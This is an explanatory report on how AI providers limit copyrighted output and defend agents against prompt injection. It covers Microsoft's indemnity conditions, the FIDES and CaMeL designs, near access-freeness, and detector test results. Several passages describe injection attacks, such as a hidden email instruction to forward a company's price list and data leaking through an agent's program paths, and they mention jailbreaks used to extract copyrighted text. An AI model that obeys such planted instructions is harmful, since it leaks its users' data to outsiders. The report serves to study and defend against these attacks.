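Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code RECITATION. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* defines this as a stop because the content "may be a recitation from a source". A separate code, IMAGE_RECITATION, applies to generated images. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* is even vaguer, saying only that the output "may resemble certain data".

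Gemini can also attach citations to an answer. Each citation marks where the quoted passage starts and ends, and has fields for the source's address, title, licence and publication date. For text, Microsoft tells customers only that something matched.

But Google does not publish the length of match that triggers either response. Google Cloud promises a citation when Gemini will "directly quote at length" from a web page or from existing code, but it does not define "at length" or explain when the model will cite a passage and when it will stop. We therefore cannot determine how Google's rules would treat the four outputs. The page of the novel might trigger a stop, since Google does not restrict the check to particular kinds of work, but a customer would have to try it to find out. The wording "may be" also allows for mistakes. A user who signs as Daniel has asked on Google's developer forum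 whether customers can turn the check off.

Google's coding assistant, Gemini Code Assist, works more like Copilot. It cites a source when it quotes code at length, and in some editors developers can change a setting to stop it from suggesting code that matches a cited source.

According to *Gemini API'de Veo 3.1 ile video üretme*, the Turkish edition of Google's guide to its video generator Veo, finished videos go through safety filters and memorisation checks to reduce privacy, copyright and bias risks. The guide does not explain how the memorisation check works. When Veo refuses a request, Google Cloud may return a support code for "third-party content", which Google describes only as guardrails related to third-party content, so a film studio could not tell whether they protect its characters, logos or footage.

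### Amazon

Bedrock Guardrails has no copyright filter, but two of its other tools could block some copyrighted material. AWS lets customers block exact words and phrases, so a music company could enter the opening lines of its best-known songs. Customers can also define forbidden topics, such as requests for lyrics. Neither tool includes an index of protected works, so the customer would have to know in advance what to block.

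Bedrock's contextual grounding check may even favour copying. It flags answers that stray from a source document, to catch invented facts. An answer that repeated the document word for word should therefore score well, even if the document were a copyrighted article.

Amazon does more for code. AWS's *Using code references* explains that its assistant, Amazon Q Developer, was trained partly on open-source projects and may suggest code similar to public code. Developers can see these suggestions in a reference log or opt out of receiving them. Both features are included in the free and paid versions. Amazon's other coding tool, Kiro, has a similar log, but it is off by default, so developers will not learn of any match unless they turn it on.

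AWS describes a code reference as information about the source that Amazon Q "used to generate" a suggestion, but similarity alone can't establish that the source was used. In GitHub's trial, most recited passages had appeared more than a hundred times, and a similarity search can't show which of those copies the model learned from. A developer who credits the project in the log may be crediting one that also copied the code.

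### OpenAI, Anthropic and refusals

The copyright safeguards on an OpenAI model depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft's checks are part of its own platform, so its limits on lyrics and news don't show what ChatGPT will allow. For Claude, the federal court in the authors' case described filters between the user and the model, but its order doesn't give a minimum length or a list of protected works. Neither Microsoft's limits nor the court's order shows how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat copied images or video.

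A provider can also train its model to refuse requests for protected text, and Microsoft's rules treat such refusals as acceptable output. Refusing doesn't require an index, so this training could protect a novel as easily as a song. But it works only if the model recognises that the user is asking for a copy. The GitHub employee who got the General Public License at the start of an empty file may not have requested anything, so this training might not have prevented the copying.

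## Copyright indemnities and the safeguards they require

Copyright filters miss some copies, and a rightsholder may then sue the customer who published one. An indemnity determines who pays for that lawsuit. Microsoft introduced one in 2023 for its paid business Copilots and extended it that November to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it rents out OpenAI's models. Smith and Nowbar, two Microsoft executives, explained in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that if a third party sues a business customer over a model's output, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement.

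The promise doesn't remove the copied passage from the answer. Rightsholders get money from it only through a lawsuit or settlement, so a novelist who never learns that a company's chatbot has reproduced a page of their book gets nothing, and neither does a songwriter who finds out but can't afford to sue get anything. The customer may still bear some costs, since the announcement mentions legal defence, judgments and settlements but not, for example, the expense of withdrawing a printed magazine.

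Smith and Nowbar argue that the promise also discourages copying, because customers must use Microsoft's filters to benefit from it. That is plausible, since the requirement gives customers a financial reason to leave the filters on. But the incentive can prevent only the copying that the filters catch, and Microsoft's text filter has no category for books.

### Five conditions

Smith and Nowbar told customers who wondered whether they could use Copilot without worrying about copyright claims, "yes, you can". The contract is less simple. In its product terms, Microsoft attaches five conditions to what it now calls the Customer Copyright Commitment, and a customer must meet all of them:

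- **Filters.** The customer must not have disabled, evaded or interfered with the product's safety systems while producing the disputed output.
- **Knowledge.** The customer must not modify, use or distribute the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe.
- **Inputs.** The customer must have sufficient rights to whatever it gave the model, including any data it used to customise the model.
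- **Trademarks.** The claim must not allege that the output, as used in trade, violates a trademark.
- **Adjustable products.** If the customer can change the product's system prompt or safety systems, it must also put in place every safeguard on a list that Microsoft publishes separately.

These conditions allow ordinary editing and fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data). An editor can correct the punctuation in a generated article without losing the cover, but would probably lose it by recognising a famous passage and printing it anyway. "Should know" is vague, and a poetry publisher might find it harder than most other companies to claim that it didn't recognise a poem. A company that fine-tunes a model on textbooks it had no right to use would fail the condition on inputs.

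The trademark condition could make coverage uncertain for images. A film studio that finds its cartoon character in an advertisement may sue for both copyright and trademark infringement, and the terms don't make clear whether Microsoft would still defend the customer against the copyright claim.

### What Azure OpenAI customers must do

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* separately lists the safeguards that its copyright indemnity requires. Every application built on Azure OpenAI needs a system prompt that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement in its output, and Microsoft supplies sample wording. The customer must also test whether the application outputs other people's content, using red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), systematic measurement or an equivalent method. The customer must address any significant, continuing copying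 it finds, keep a report of the results and fixes, and give Microsoft the report if a claim arises.

For applications that do open-ended writing, such as journalism or writing assistance, the customer must also set both the protected-text filter and the jailbreak filter to block. For applications that generate code, the customer must set the jailbreak filter to block, but Microsoft lets the customer choose whether the protected-code filter blocks matches or only annotates them. A customer who chooses annotation must comply with any licence that Microsoft cites for the disputed code.

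Microsoft adds no filter requirements for image models, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper or other uses, but the system prompt and the test report are still compulsory. Microsoft's list therefore doesn't require any filter that compares images with protected works.

The required filters are on by default, but the developer still has to add the system prompt and run the tests. A customer that asks Microsoft for a defence must show that it complied. A small company that kept every default and never tested its application would not qualify.

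Customers can also lose the indemnity by following Microsoft's advice on false positives. A customer who switches the jailbreak filter from blocking to annotating in a writing or coding application no longer meets the copyright conditions. A developer who gives an agent its own guardrail without the copyright checks has probably lost the indemnity too.

Coverage is also limited under asynchronous filtering, in which the user sees the answer before the filter has finished checking it. Since 21 May 2024, Microsoft has not covered text that the filter flags afterwards. It covers code flagged afterwards only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

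The exception doesn't apply if the filter never flags the text. With ordinary blocking, the lawsuits that reach Microsoft should also mostly concern copies its filter missed, because users never see the ones it catches. Microsoft could therefore have to defend a customer over a page of a novel, which the filter isn't designed to find, as long as the customer had the filter on and met the other conditions.

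### Why the jailbreak filter is on the list

Someone trying to get copyrighted text from a model may first have to get past its training, as Ahmed and colleagues did with two hosted models. This explains why Microsoft makes its copyright indemnity depend on a security filter. It may also explain why Microsoft is stricter about that filter than about the code filter, which customers may set to annotate.

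The document-attack filter is not on the list, so a customer can leave it off and keep the indemnity. Microsoft evidently had in mind a user who deliberately makes the model copy, rather than an outsider who hides instructions in an email. Smith and Nowbar justify the conditions on the grounds that people may intentionally misuse the technology. Microsoft's choice makes sense for copyright, because an outsider gains little by making a company's assistant reproduce a novel, unless the aim is to get the company sued.

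But the list is a poor guide to security, because an application can satisfy every item and still have no filter against indirect prompt injection. The commitment covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not pay for the harm if malicious instructions in a supplier's email made an assistant leak customer records.

### GitHub's separate rule

To be indemnified, GitHub Copilot customers must either set the duplicate-detection filter to block suggestions that match public code, or allow matches and comply with the licences that Copilot cites. They don't need a special system prompt or a test report. An earlier version of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* gave no defence unless the filter was set to block. GitHub then extended its indemnity to Business and Enterprise customers who allow matches and comply with the licences.

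Complying with the licence on matching code can be difficult. Some open-source licences require only credit, but the GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to release the program's source code. A company that sells closed software would therefore do better to block matches. A developer who never opens the session log of Copilot's cloud agent could also miss a match, break the licence and so lose the indemnity.

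Whether the indemnity still applies after a programmer edits a suggestion is less clear. In a post for customers, Microsoft describes the Copilot indemnity as covering an "unmodified suggestion", whereas its general product terms allow changes unless the customer knows or should know that the result is likely to infringe. The contract matters more than the post, but customers have different contracts. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, its Generative AI Services Terms apply to customers who buy generative AI services directly from GitHub, an older set applies to those who bought Copilot directly before 5 March 2026, and a Microsoft agreement applies to those who buy through Microsoft.

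Since 9 July 2025, GitHub has also indemnified volume customers who use preview versions of its software, and the usual cap on liability does not apply. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) notes that the change does not affect individual users.

| Product or use | Filters the customer must have on | What else the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, open-ended text | Protected text and jailbreak, both blocking | System prompt and test report |
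| Azure OpenAI, code | Jailbreak, blocking; protected code, blocking or annotating | System prompt and test report; comply with cited licences if annotating |
| Azure OpenAI, images, speech and other uses | None on the list, though disabling a built-in filter can still end the cover | System prompt and test report |
| Copilots with fixed safety systems | Those built into the product | Nothing on the list |
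| GitHub Copilot | Duplicate detection, blocking or annotating | Comply with cited licences if annotating |

All of these promises depend on the product as well as the model inside it. A company that uses a GPT model through Azure can qualify for Microsoft's commitment, but one that uses the same model directly from OpenAI must rely on OpenAI's contract. Customers of Google, Amazon and Anthropic must likewise rely on those companies' terms. Microsoft's conditions suggest checking which products each indemnity covers, which filters it requires, and how it treats edited output, fine-tuning and trademarks.

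### What Microsoft changed in 2026

On 1 June 2026 Microsoft removed the GitHub Copilot section from its product terms. Its *Summary of Changes* says the section was no longer needed because GitHub had adopted terms similar to Microsoft's in March. Microsoft's August log records a clarification of "Covered Product", the term that determines which products the commitment protects.

SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) found that in June Microsoft also deleted a paragraph naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, as a covered product. Microsoft's log entry for that part of the terms lists only a change concerning liability for search queries. SAMexpert concludes that the cover continues, because Microsoft's list of required safeguards still has a section on Copilot Studio. However, if a customer connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, that model's output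 is covered only if the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the safeguards required there.

In its August edition, SAMexpert reports that Microsoft reworded the condition on adjustable products, though the change seems minor. The condition used to name Azure OpenAI and "any other" covered product of the same kind, and now it applies to all of them. SAMexpert also reports that the definition of a covered product refers to eligible Azure OpenAI models and "any Copilot", so customers should not assume that it includes the Meta or xAI models that Microsoft also offers.

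A greater risk for customers is that the required safeguards are on a separate web page. The product terms are fixed from purchase or renewal until the subscription ends, but Microsoft can add safeguards to the page during that time. Customers usually have six months to adopt a new safeguard, though one for a new service or feature can apply from launch. An application that qualified when it was built may therefore stop qualifying even if it hasn't changed. It would be prudent for customers to save a dated copy of the page with each test report.

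### A customer switches off one filter

Suppose a magazine publisher uses a writing assistant that runs on Azure OpenAI. The protected-text filter keeps blocking song quotations in the magazine's music reviews, so a developer switches it off in March. In April the assistant produces a feature that contains a page of a novel, word for word. The magazine prints the feature, and the novelist sues.

The publisher has the right system prompt, a thorough test report and a working jailbreak filter. Microsoft can still refuse to defend it because the publisher had disabled a filter when the assistant produced the page, and its writing application lacked a required safeguard.

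The conditions depend on the publisher's settings, not on whether the filter would have made a difference. The publisher would be in the same position if it had switched off only the jailbreak filter and nobody had attempted a jailbreak. Microsoft can apply this rule more easily than one that requires an argument over what a filter would have caught. But the rule is harsh on the publisher, which loses its cover over a filter that probably would have missed the page anyway, because it has no category for books. A court might interpret the terms more generously, but the publisher would have to argue for that while also defending itself against the novelist.

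The publisher could face a further cost if the novelist also sued Microsoft. A customer's volume licence may require it to defend Microsoft against the same kind of claim, but Microsoft suspends that duty when the customer meets all the conditions. The publisher does not meet them, so it might have to pay for Microsoft's defence as well as its own.

None of this makes the novelist's claim stronger. The publisher can still argue fair use, just as it could have done with Microsoft's lawyers.

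The publisher would probably have kept its cover if the developer had switched the filter back on before the assistant wrote the feature, because Microsoft's conditions apply to the system as it was when it produced the disputed output. The publisher would still have had to prove when the setting changed. Even then, the cover might not extend to a reprint, because after the novelist's lawyer complained, the publisher could hardly claim it had no reason to know that the page was likely to infringe.

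## What theory says these safeguards can guarantee

Keeping every filter on, as the indemnities require, does not guarantee that a customer will catch the next attack or copy. Filters examine only the text, but whether a text is an attack or an infringement depends partly on facts outside it. Researchers who want guarantees have therefore turned to other methods. They limit what outside text can cause an agent to do, to defend against prompt injection, and how much training on a work can raise the probability of reproducing it, to defend against copying.

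### Instructions and data in one stream

A model reads the developer's rules, the manager's request and a supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, so markers around the email are just more tokens. The provider also can't block all of the email's influence, because then the model couldn't summarise it.

David C therefore describes filters, training and marking (the method behind Spotlighting) as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

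Another weakness of a classifier trained on known attacks is that its detection rate is an average over some collection of attacks, whereas a guarantee would have to cover any attack the attacker picks. If a filter catches 99 per cent of a collection, the attacker will look for attacks like the 1 per cent it misses.

More training examples would not remove every error, because the same words can be honest or malicious. Suppose an email tells the purchasing assistant that a supplier has new bank details and asks it to update the records. Either the supplier or a fraudster could have written it. A filter that uses only the text must classify the email the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. OpenAI compares spotting a well-developed injection to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

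### Whether anyone can solve it

In December 2025 David C wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

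David C argues from how models work, while OpenAI argues from the behavior of attackers, whom it compares to scammers who keep adapting. OpenAI's argument leaves more room for optimism. In March 2026 the company wrote that it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would, though such a model may not always be feasible or affordable. Even that level of resistance would not guarantee that every attack fails.

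David C and OpenAI are both making judgements about current technology, and neither has proved that a solution is impossible. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that limit explicitly in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models.

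### Limiting what outside text can cause

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, after reading a stranger's email, an assistant should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

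| Design | How it limits the text | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the injection is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
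| Dual LLM | One language model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The service removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Affect the earlier step, such as the choice of database query |

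The action selector is the safest of these designs against poisoned documents but also the least useful, because developers have to foresee every action. The other designs are more flexible but give weaker protection. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a boss, a fixed plan prevents a poisoned calendar entry from adding a second recipient, but the entry can still change what the email says.

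CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also protects the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts whatever the program needs from emails or web pages. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and permitted readers. A policy checks these tags before every tool call and allows or denies it.

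The tags matter because a fixed plan can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an untagged agent in which an injection makes the reading model quote a user's notes in a reply. The plan always included sending a reply, so the notes go out with it. Tags let the software stop that reply, but they can miss information leaked by the path the program takes. If the program takes one path when an answer is 1 and another when it is 0, an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and anyone who sees which path the program took learns something about them.

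CaMeL's use of Python also makes programs harder to check before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

### A supplier's email in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design that combines the dual-LLM idea with labels on all the data an agent handles. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the software combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result.

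Suppose the purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarise the three latest supplier emails and send the summary to Priya in finance. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's price list to an outside address. The task would run as follows, adapting an example from Costa and colleagues:

1. The planning model reads the manager's request, which is trusted, and calls the email tool.
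2. The tool returns three emails, whose text carries an "untrusted" label. The software stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable's contents. The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction and may follow it, but all it can do is write text. Its summary goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
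4. The planning model asks to send the second variable to Priya. The software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted text. Both came from the manager, so the summary goes out.

The price list is not forwarded because the planning model never received the instruction to send it. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the emails also chooses the next action. Under the same rule, the software would have to block all sending once that model had read an email, whether or not the email contained an attack.

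Costa and colleagues' confidentiality labels list an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If the three emails come from three suppliers, the manager is the only person allowed to read all of them, so a strict policy would block sending the summary to Priya. A looser policy allows any disclosure requested in a trusted instruction, on the assumption that the user meant it. It is much more practical for office work, but it relies on users knowing what they are sending.

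Some tasks require the planning model to use information from the emails. For example, the manager might ask for a calendar entry only if a supplier has requested a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no before passing it to the planning model. An attacker could force a false "yes", but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. The developer still has to decide whether a one-bit answer from an untrusted source is safe enough to act on.

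### What FIDES guarantees, and at what cost

With suitable policies, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text cannot directly determine a consequential action, and that labelled data cannot flow directly to anyone outside its list of readers. These guarantees hold however the attacker words the injection, an assurance no classifier can offer.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- **Trusted users and developers.** FIDES treats the user's message, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted. It offers no protection if the user is the attacker, or pastes in text from a malicious website.
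- **Correct labels.** Someone has to decide which sources are trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a developer might promote a document to "trusted" after an injection classifier passes it, but warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. The guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier.
- **Direct flows only.** An observer may learn a little from which tools the agent calls and in what order. FIDES also ignores clues such as timing. Blocking every indirect flow would rule out most useful work.

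FIDES also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The hidden instruction could make the summary empty or slant it towards one supplier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a tampered message can also carry a new injection to a colleague, so Priya's own assistant would need to treat the summary as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use, and with the policies on, FIDES stopped every attack. A company wouldn't have a list of the fields attackers will use. The test therefore shows that the software enforces its labels, not whether a real company would label its data correctly.

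The cost in usefulness was large. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

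GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, caused part of this loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Newer models should do better still.

A better model can't complete the tasks that FIDES blocks by design. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because an instruction in a file looks just like an injection. This restriction may be tolerable for an assistant that mostly summarises and drafts. A company that wants an agent to pay whatever invoices arrive would have to approve payments itself or accept the risk of injection.

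### What hosted services offer

In July 2025, Microsoft listed FIDES and the six design patterns under research for its next generation of defences, separately from the protections it was offering customers. Its researchers have published a FIDES tutorial, so developers can build something similar. Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor check the text they receive but do not track where each value came from.

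Hosted services do offer narrower deterministic limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that turns off features an attacker could use to send data out. The setting launched for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so a request carrying stolen data can't reach an attacker's site through browsing. Users also lose agent mode and deep research, which are among the features most useful for long tasks.

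Lockdown Mode does not stop injections from reaching the model. A poisoned file can still make an answer wrong, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the setting will prevent every data leak, because connected apps may provide another route. In employer-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay on. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

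Ordinary ChatGPT has a smaller safeguard called Safe Url. When the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. For links, OpenAI's stated aim is to keep an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address it fetches. OpenAI does not promise that the page at that address is trustworthy.

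### Why matching text cannot settle infringement

Copyright filters also have to evaluate text without the facts around it. To prove copying in the United States, a rightsholder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Courts apply the similarity test differently. Federal courts in the western states ask whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel" (Cohen, 2025, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*).

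An exact-match filter can miss infringing text and flag lawful text. A retelling of a novel that renames every character and rewords every sentence might infringe without containing a single match. A page of Dickens would match exactly but would not infringe, because the copyright has expired. Looser matching would catch more retellings, but it would also flag books that share only a plot idea, which copyright does not protect. Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2022 that blocking word-for-word output does not prevent memorisation and can create false confidence.

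Even a perfect test of similarity would not settle whether a use is lawful. Suppose an AI service produces the same verse of a song for two magazines, and only one has a licence to print it. A filter that checks only the output must treat both magazines alike. Giving the filter a list of each customer's licences would help with that case. Fair use is harder to check because it depends on how the customer uses the verse. A critic quoting it in a review has a much better claim to fair use than a company printing it on a greeting card, and the customer may not decide how to use it until after the filter has run.

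### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model trained on a copyrighted work with a "safe" model that never saw it, rather than judging individual outputs. If the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to outputs, the work has had little effect on what the first model produces.

Call the work C and the model p. Under the stricter version of their definition, p is *k*-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C in its training data, every prompt x and every output y:

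p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The left side is the probability that p gives output y to prompt x, and safe_C is a model trained without C. The number k measures the permitted gap in bits. If k is 0, the two models must behave identically, and each extra bit doubles the maximum ratio between their probabilities. With k = 3, p can be at most eight times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. If the safe model would reproduce a poem by chance once in a billion answers, p may do so at most eight times in a billion.

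The same limit applies to any group of outputs, including all those a court would find substantially similar to the poem, so the provider doesn't need software that can recognise similarity.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. Suppose the training data contains two poems, A and B. The provider splits the data in two, with one poem in each part, and trains a model on each part. The first model outputs poem A with probability 0.5 and ordinary text otherwise. The second does the same with poem B, and both models assign the same probabilities to ordinary text. The provider then gives every output the lower of its two probabilities. Poem A has a probability of 0.5 in one model and 0 in the other, so it gets 0, and so does poem B. Ordinary text keeps its total of 0.5, which the provider doubles so that the probabilities add up to 1.

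The combined model never outputs either poem. No output is more than twice as likely as in either original model, so k = 1.

In an experiment with small language models, the average k was about 0.23 bits per token, while the models' average uncertainty about each token was about 3.2 bits. If those averages held throughout a 100-token passage, the combined model could be about seven million times as likely as the safe one to reproduce it. The safe model's chance would be around 1 in 2^322, so the combined model's chance would be at most around 1 in 2^300. Vyas and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind this kind of estimate won't strictly hold. Their larger model had 350 million parameters, far fewer than the models that hosted services sell.

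### Objections to near access-freeness

Cohen proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce training data word for word. One way this can happen is over many prompts, because the limit applies to each answer separately and a model can reveal k bits of a work at a time. At k = 5, a user could recover a 1,000-bit passage in 200 answers.

A single prompt that describes only the work's ideas could also produce a copy, as the two-poem method shows. Suppose that, given a description of poem A, the first model outputs only the poem, while the second spreads its probability thinly over every possible text. The poem is then the only output to which both models give any probability, so it becomes certain when the provider rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The formula still holds, but k is so large for that prompt that the guarantee gives no useful protection.

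These proofs rely on specially chosen training methods, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. But the proofs show that meeting the definition is not enough to prevent copying. A provider would also have to show that k stays small on the prompts people use and track what a user can collect over many answers.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object that no mathematical guarantee of this kind can capture copyright law. They group near access-freeness with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training item can affect a model, and argue that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". Privacy methods are meant to hide what a model learned from an item, whereas copyright law lets people learn a work's ideas and sometimes quote it.

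Cohen agrees with them about the law but calls their argument a straw man, because neither Cohen nor Vyas and colleagues claim that copyright is a form of privacy. Vyas and colleagues distinguished the two. Near access-freeness lets a model use a work's ideas, and it even allows the model's weights to contain the whole training set, as long as the outputs stay within the limit. Their definition is also more cautious than the law because it leaves out fair use.

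The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Vyas and colleagues wrote that their definition "reduces the task of determining a copyright infringement" to choosing an acceptable k and a suitable safe model. Elkin-Koren and colleagues have good reason to resist that claim. A low k is evidence that a particular work had little effect on an output, but a court would still have to decide whether the similarity was substantial and whether the use was fair.

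Cohen reports a sharper legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. This matters most when the supposedly safe model was trained on another copy. A famous song may appear on thousands of websites, and deleting the official version would leave the rest. The provider would have to find all of them, along with translations and long quotations, before it could call any model safe. Cohen concedes that this is unrealistic for the huge collections used to train general-purpose models.

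Cohen's own proposal protects users who do not themselves cause the copying. It compares the real model with a "clean room", in which the same user works with a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. If the user would be very unlikely to copy the work in the clean room, the chance of copying it with the real model must also stay below a chosen limit. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back gets no protection, because the same copying would happen in the clean room.

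Cohen proves that training with differential privacy meets this standard if the data also satisfies a strict rule against duplicate copyrighted material. Following that rule again requires finding every copy, which may be practical for a smaller, carefully chosen collection. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub promises such a limit for its copyright filters.

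## Tests of prompt-injection detectors on fixed sets of prompts

Without a guarantee, customers need to know how often a prompt-injection filter fails. In the simplest tests, researchers give the filter a fixed set of prompts, each labelled as an attack or as harmless, and count its mistakes.

### Misses, false alarms and the F1 score

Suppose a set has 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and a filter flags 90 of the attacks and one of the harmless prompts. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is 90 per cent, and its false positive rate is 1 per cent.

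Many studies report a single number, the F1 score. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The filter above flagged 91 prompts, 90 of them correctly, so its precision is 98.9 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.94 out of 1.

But precision depends on the share of attacks that the researchers put in the set. Half the prompts in this example are attacks, whereas nearly all the documents that an office assistant reads will be harmless. Suppose the assistant reads a million documents and one in 10,000 contains an injection. The same filter catches 90 of the 100 injected documents, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only about one flag in 112 is a real attack, and the F1 score drops from 0.94 to 0.02.

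The rate of one attack in 10,000 is only an illustration, but the problem arises whenever attacks are rare. Staff who review the flags will soon stop reading them carefully. If the filter blocks automatically, it will block 9,999 legitimate documents. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would cut the false alarms to about 1,000.

Customers can often reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold for flagging text, but the filter then misses more attacks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a model called Clef-Flash-9B on 150 attacks and 150 harmless prompts. The model caught about 83 per cent of the attacks at its default threshold, and at least 96 per cent with the threshold set to allow a 1 per cent false positive rate. Differences between detectors at default settings therefore partly reflect where each developer set the threshold.

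The larger models in that test flagged none of the 150 harmless prompts at the default threshold. With so few prompts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent (the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval), which would mean about 24,000 false alarms in the million-document example.

### Four tests that include hosted filters

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, used the same language model on every platform, and set every filter to its strictest level. The attacks were 123 jailbreaks that had already worked on at least one model.

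| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions. Customers on less strict settings would probably see fewer false alarms and more misses. Unit 42 lists 51 misses for Platform 1, which leaves seven jailbreaks unaccounted for.

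Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tested Microsoft's Prompt Shields by name. They are academics at the University of Edinburgh, and they chose their tools in the summer of 2024. They don't report any settings for Microsoft's filter. Their 500 prompts mix injections, jailbreaks and attempts to reveal the system prompt. They ran the set once on its own and once with the application's system prompt in front of each prompt, and then ran a public collection called Deepset. Lakera Guard, a hosted filter from a security company, took the same tests:

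| Test | Prompt Shields: detection rate | Prompt Shields: false positive rate | Lakera Guard: detection rate | Lakera Guard: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 36.4% | 6.6% | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| With system prompt | 48.0% | 7.4% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Deepset | 38.9% | 0% | 70.7% | 0.7% |

Microsoft's filter missed more than half of the attacks in every test, and its F1 score on the prompts alone was 0.53. About three-quarters of the 500 prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.86, higher than any of the dedicated security tools.

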